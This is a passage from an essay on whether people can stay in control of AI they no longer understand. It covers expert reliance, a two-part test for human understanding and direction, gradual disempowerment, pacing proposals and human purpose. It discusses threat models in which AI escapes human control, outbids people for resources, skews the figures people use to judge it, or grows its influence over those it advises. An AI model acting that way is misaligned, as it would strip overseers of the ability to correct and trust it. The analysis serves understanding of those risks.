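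But experts also influence the goals. A surgeon who mentions only two of five possible treatments has already made part of the decision. Suppose a superintelligence finds a thousand ways to supply a city with electricity and shows the mayor three. The mayor could still decide a great deal by asking it to rank all thousand by price, expected deaths or land used, but could not ask for a ranking by a danger they had never heard of.

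### What makes it safe to rely on experts

People can rely on human experts partly because they can ask a rival expert, sue, see the results for themselves and dismiss an expert who does badly. These safeguards would all be weaker if all the experts were AI systems, some more so than others.

Rival AI systems would be useful for checking one another only to the extent that they made different mistakes. A second opinion from a doctor is useful because different doctors tend to make different mistakes. If three doctors each miss a certain tumour in 10% of patients, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it in only 0.1%. Three copies of the same AI model would all miss it in the same 10%. If three different models each missed it in 10%, but half of those misses came from a shared blind spot, all three would miss it in about 5%.

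Courts could still make AI companies pay for harm. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Dario Amodei's view that companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every AI law. thezvi agrees but thinks liability alone can't ensure safety. Liability would also be hard to apply to an invention nobody understood, because to decide whether a company was careless, a court has to know what a careful company would have noticed, and it normally asks human experts.

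People could most reliably judge a technology they don't understand by its visible results. A patient can tell whether their knee still hurts, even if an AI designed the artificial joint. This check fails for harms that take twenty years to appear. It also weakens if AI systems collect and report the figures that people use to judge them, so people would need some measurements they could make themselves.

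The power to dismiss experts depends on having someone to replace them. A minister can sack the head of the electricity grid because other people know how to run it. If only AI systems knew how, the minister could replace one system with another but could not run the grid without them, so the government might never dare to use its legal right to switch them all off.

### Heidari and Mohseni's two-part test

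In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Hoda Heidari and Aydin Mohseni of Carnegie Mellon University include keeping human skills alive among their requirements. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why. People would and should use its vaccines, but nobody could explain why the vaccines worked, or carry on if the oracle disappeared. They assume throughout that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human scientists, so their argument doesn't depend on the faults of current AI.

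They argue that one indispensable aim of science is *durable collective human understanding*. A community has this when its members share a grasp of how and why the world works and pass it on to new members. No single person has to understand everything, but together they must be able to explain a claim and its limits, challenge it, reject it if necessary, and keep these skills without depending wholly on a particular AI system.

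From this aim they derive a test with two parts:

1. **Human understanding.** Scientists may hand a task to AI only if their community could still explain the results, argue for them and challenge them on its own, and would not lose the skills this takes.
2. **Human direction.** People who are accountable for their decisions must judge which questions matter and what the findings mean. The public and its institutions set the goals, and researchers judge hypotheses, methods and interpretations.

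The test allows AI to suggest hypotheses, search the literature and check that results reproduce. But a named researcher must be accountable for the choice of each question and have real authority to reject the AI's suggestions. Young researchers should do more of the work themselves until they are competent. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well and saved little time.

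The labels "verified" and "understood" help scientists keep track of what they have yet to explain. Scientists reporting a result found by AI would state whether anyone can explain why it holds, and those who later relied on an unexplained result would say so. This would have been useful for the machine proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, which relies on two other new results. Funders would pay people to explain verified findings, starting with those whose failure would do serious harm or be hard to reverse and those on which many others depend.

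Heidari disclosed that she wrote the paper's thesis and first draft without AI, but adopted the wording of the two-part test from Claude's suggestions with minor changes. This is consistent with the test, which is about whether people can defend a claim, regardless of who first phrased it.

### Testing their replies

One objection to insisting on human understanding is that people could die waiting for a cure that AI working alone would have found years sooner. Heidari and Mohseni reply that their framework governs what scientists record as understood, not what doctors may use. A drug that passes its trials can go to patients immediately while researchers work out how it acts. In an emergency, scientists could leave the research to AI, provided that the stakes were exceptional, people made the decision democratically and openly, and researchers later gave priority to studying the results.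 Heidari and Mohseni concede that money spent explaining a cure that works can't go towards finding the next one.

This answers most of the objection, but it also shows that people can control some technologies without understanding them. Heidari and Mohseni say that deploying something nobody understands gives up the ability to anticipate, contest and correct its consequences. The history of the sedative thalidomide supports only part of that claim. In 1961 doctors linked it to severe birth defects and its German manufacturer withdrew it, but researchers didn't identify the main protein it acts on until 2010. People corrected the mistake decades before they could explain it, but they hadn't anticipated it, and the drug had injured about 10,000 babies. Understanding is therefore most valuable where even one disaster would be unacceptable, which is a good reason to explain the riskiest findings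 first.

Another objection is that scientists have always depended on things they don't personally understand. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when one scientist relies on another, somebody in the community still has the understanding, and colleagues can question that person. If AI took over a task, there could be nobody left who understood it. They also discuss the philosopher Ortmann, who argues that an AI only needs to be reliable. They answer that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but that science also aims at understanding. That won't persuade someone who only wants science to produce cures. Their practical reason is more convincing, which is that people need to confirm that an AI remains accurate in new areas and is pursuing their goals, and they can't do this if every check relies on AI. Heidari and Mohseni accept that this reason would matter less if people could verify that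 AI shared their goals.

Heidari and Mohseni also consider an AI that knows human values perfectly, and compare it to a machine that predicts elections without error. Announcing the predicted winner would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and choosing. But voters can choose a government without understanding monetary policy. Similarly, the emergency rule suspends the requirement for understanding but still requires human direction. So even in their framework, people can direct research they don't understand, at least for a while.

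### Institutions that no longer need people

Voting gives people a say only if governments respect the result. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people, and that AI could remove this need without a sudden takeover.

People influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also have influence because institutions need them. States need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which has given governments reasons to build schools and extend political rights. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, so companies have to attract people as workers and as customers. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate this second kind of influence because they have never seen a society without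 it.

They expect the change to go roughly as follows:

1. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work, and companies that keep people in charge lose to companies that don't.
2. Money stops flowing mainly to workers, so people have less to spend and strikes lose their force.
3. States come to live on taxes from AI profits, which gives them less reason to listen to citizens.
4. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder to protect the role of people.

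In the milder outcome, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

In this account, people lose influence mainly because nobody needs their work. Incomprehensible technology also contributes by making the economy harder to regulate, but people could lose influence even if they understood every invention perfectly. The threat to people's ability to direct the world, like the threat to jobs, therefore doesn't depend on premise 2.

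Oil-rich countries partly test the theory, because their governments can live on income that depends little on most citizens' work. Saudi Arabia has given its citizens generous benefits but no national elections, which fits the theory. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. So a government with another source of income doesn't necessarily stop listening to its citizens, at least if strong institutions came first. But Norway still needs people to run its hospitals, courts and army, while the theory is about a state that doesn't need people for this work.

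States also support pensioners and severely disabled people who will never work, which shows that institutions can serve people for reasons other than their usefulness. But the taxpayers who fund this support are people too, and many have elderly parents or expect to grow old themselves.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption, in Kulveit and colleagues' account and similar ones, that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. Progress depends on chip factories, power stations and political permission, and mass unemployment or a voters' revolt could disrupt any of these. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that those who resist AI lose to those who don't. That reply is strong when a single company or country resists, but weak if most of the world does.

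Other papers add detail to this theory. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how institutions could come to see human deliberation as a slow and expensive bottleneck and hand over more decisions. People would then lose the skill to make those decisions, and eventually the ability to challenge them. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models the same danger mathematically on a smaller scale, with an AI adviser whose influence over the person it advises can grow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people would be permanently disempowered only if they also had no realistic way to regain their influence. All three papers describe how people could lose control, but they don't show that it is happening. They also suggest what to watch for, such as whether a government could still reverse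 a decision to hand a task to AI.

### Would waiting 60 to 90 days help?

AI companies have begun to propose limits that would keep people in control. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety measures improved and people became more capable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the same day that AI systems "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Altman's statement is a cautious version of premise 4.

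OpenAI suggests setting the limits partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the plan doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether people understand what a model has invented.

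On the same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a law. One would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait. Amodei opposes a general pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. Anthropic will start with a voluntary wait of 14 days and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

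Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that if the longer wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from a very uncertain model. Lifland likes the idea but wants a longer wait, and would prefer an immediate pause in AI research followed by an international agreement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher about the 14 days. He calculates that if six more generations of models remained before people lost control, the waits would add 6 × 14 = 84 days in total.

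Ninety days can be enough to learn the key ideas of one important result. Mathematicians took about two weeks to understand the key ideas in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but dozens of people worked on it, and they could not have done the same for all 372 results in OpenAI's October release.

The proposed wait also only restricts using a new model to improve AI. A company could still use the model to design drugs and prove theorems during the 90 days, so the backlog of unexplained results might keep growing. In the earlier backlog model, AI's output doubles every year and people can absorb 100 results a year. If each doubling needs a new generation of AI, and a wait of two and a half months stretches the time between doublings from 12 months to 14.5, AI would produce about 17,500 results in the tenth year instead of 51,200. The smaller number is still 175 times what people could absorb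 that year.

Extra time also helps people understand a technology only if they spend it studying that technology. Anthropic used its delay to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. That work was sensible, but it doesn't explain anything a model has discovered.

A wait may do more to help people understand the new model itself. Testers could look for hidden goals or dangerous abilities before the model helped to build its successor. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" of work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. That is at least four times the length of a single 90-day wait, though repeated waits would add up.

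### Mattering without being useful

Even people who had lost all influence would still matter morally, just as infants do without understanding any technology. In 1789 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote that the question to ask about animals was whether they could suffer, not whether they could reason or talk. By that standard, people who couldn't understand new technology would still matter, because they would be just as able to suffer.

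Immanuel Kant based human dignity on the capacity to reason. This makes it harder to explain why infants matter, but it protects adults' dignity just as well, because they only need to have that capacity, not more of it than anyone else. A cleverer machine therefore wouldn't take away their dignity, just as a cleverer person doesn't.

A superintelligence might matter morally too, and people might then have to compete with it for resources. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gets far more happiness from any resource than anyone else does. A rule to maximise total happiness would require giving the monster everything, even though other people's happiness would still count fully. Nozick meant this as an argument against the rule, and many philosophers accept his argument. But someone who accepts the rule has to take the possibility of such an AI seriously.

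Mattering morally also doesn't guarantee good treatment. Cattle can suffer, and most people think their suffering is bad, yet many farms keep them in poor conditions. Infants usually do much better because adults who love them have the power to look after them. If people had no power, they would depend on the AI systems, or the owners of those systems, to care about them in a similar way.

### Purpose when no effort is needed

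In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes that all of this goes well and asks what people would do if machines could do everything better. He distinguishes losing one's job from a deeper redundancy that would also affect life outside work. People exercise to stay healthy, but a drug might keep them healthy without it. They study to gain knowledge, but some future technology might put it directly into their brains. They spend hours choosing furniture, but a machine that knew their taste might choose better.

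Bostrom thinks such a life could still be very good. People could enjoy pleasure, beautiful experiences and activities worth doing for their own sake. They could also give themselves artificial purposes, such as climbing a mountain without help. Some purposes would be less artificial because other people care who does the task. A friend may want a letter you wrote yourself, and some traditions continue only if people take part in them.

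Bernard Suits had reached a similar view in *The Grasshopper* (1978), which defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In his utopia, people already have the answer to every scientific question. Someone who loved research could still work on a question without looking up the answer, as people do with crosswords.

The philosopher Thomas Hurka criticised this ideal in *Games and the Good* (2006), long before Bostrom's book. Hurka agreed that difficult games are worth playing, but argued that an equally difficult activity is better if its goal is also valuable. On this view, someone who finds a cure for malaria achieves more than someone who works it out again as a puzzle. If Hurka is right, people in Bostrom's world would lose a valuable kind of achievement, however happy they were. But few people would want malaria to continue in order to preserve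 the chance to cure it.

This objection applies less to understanding than to curing diseases, because a person who wants to understand a machine's proof still has to learn it.
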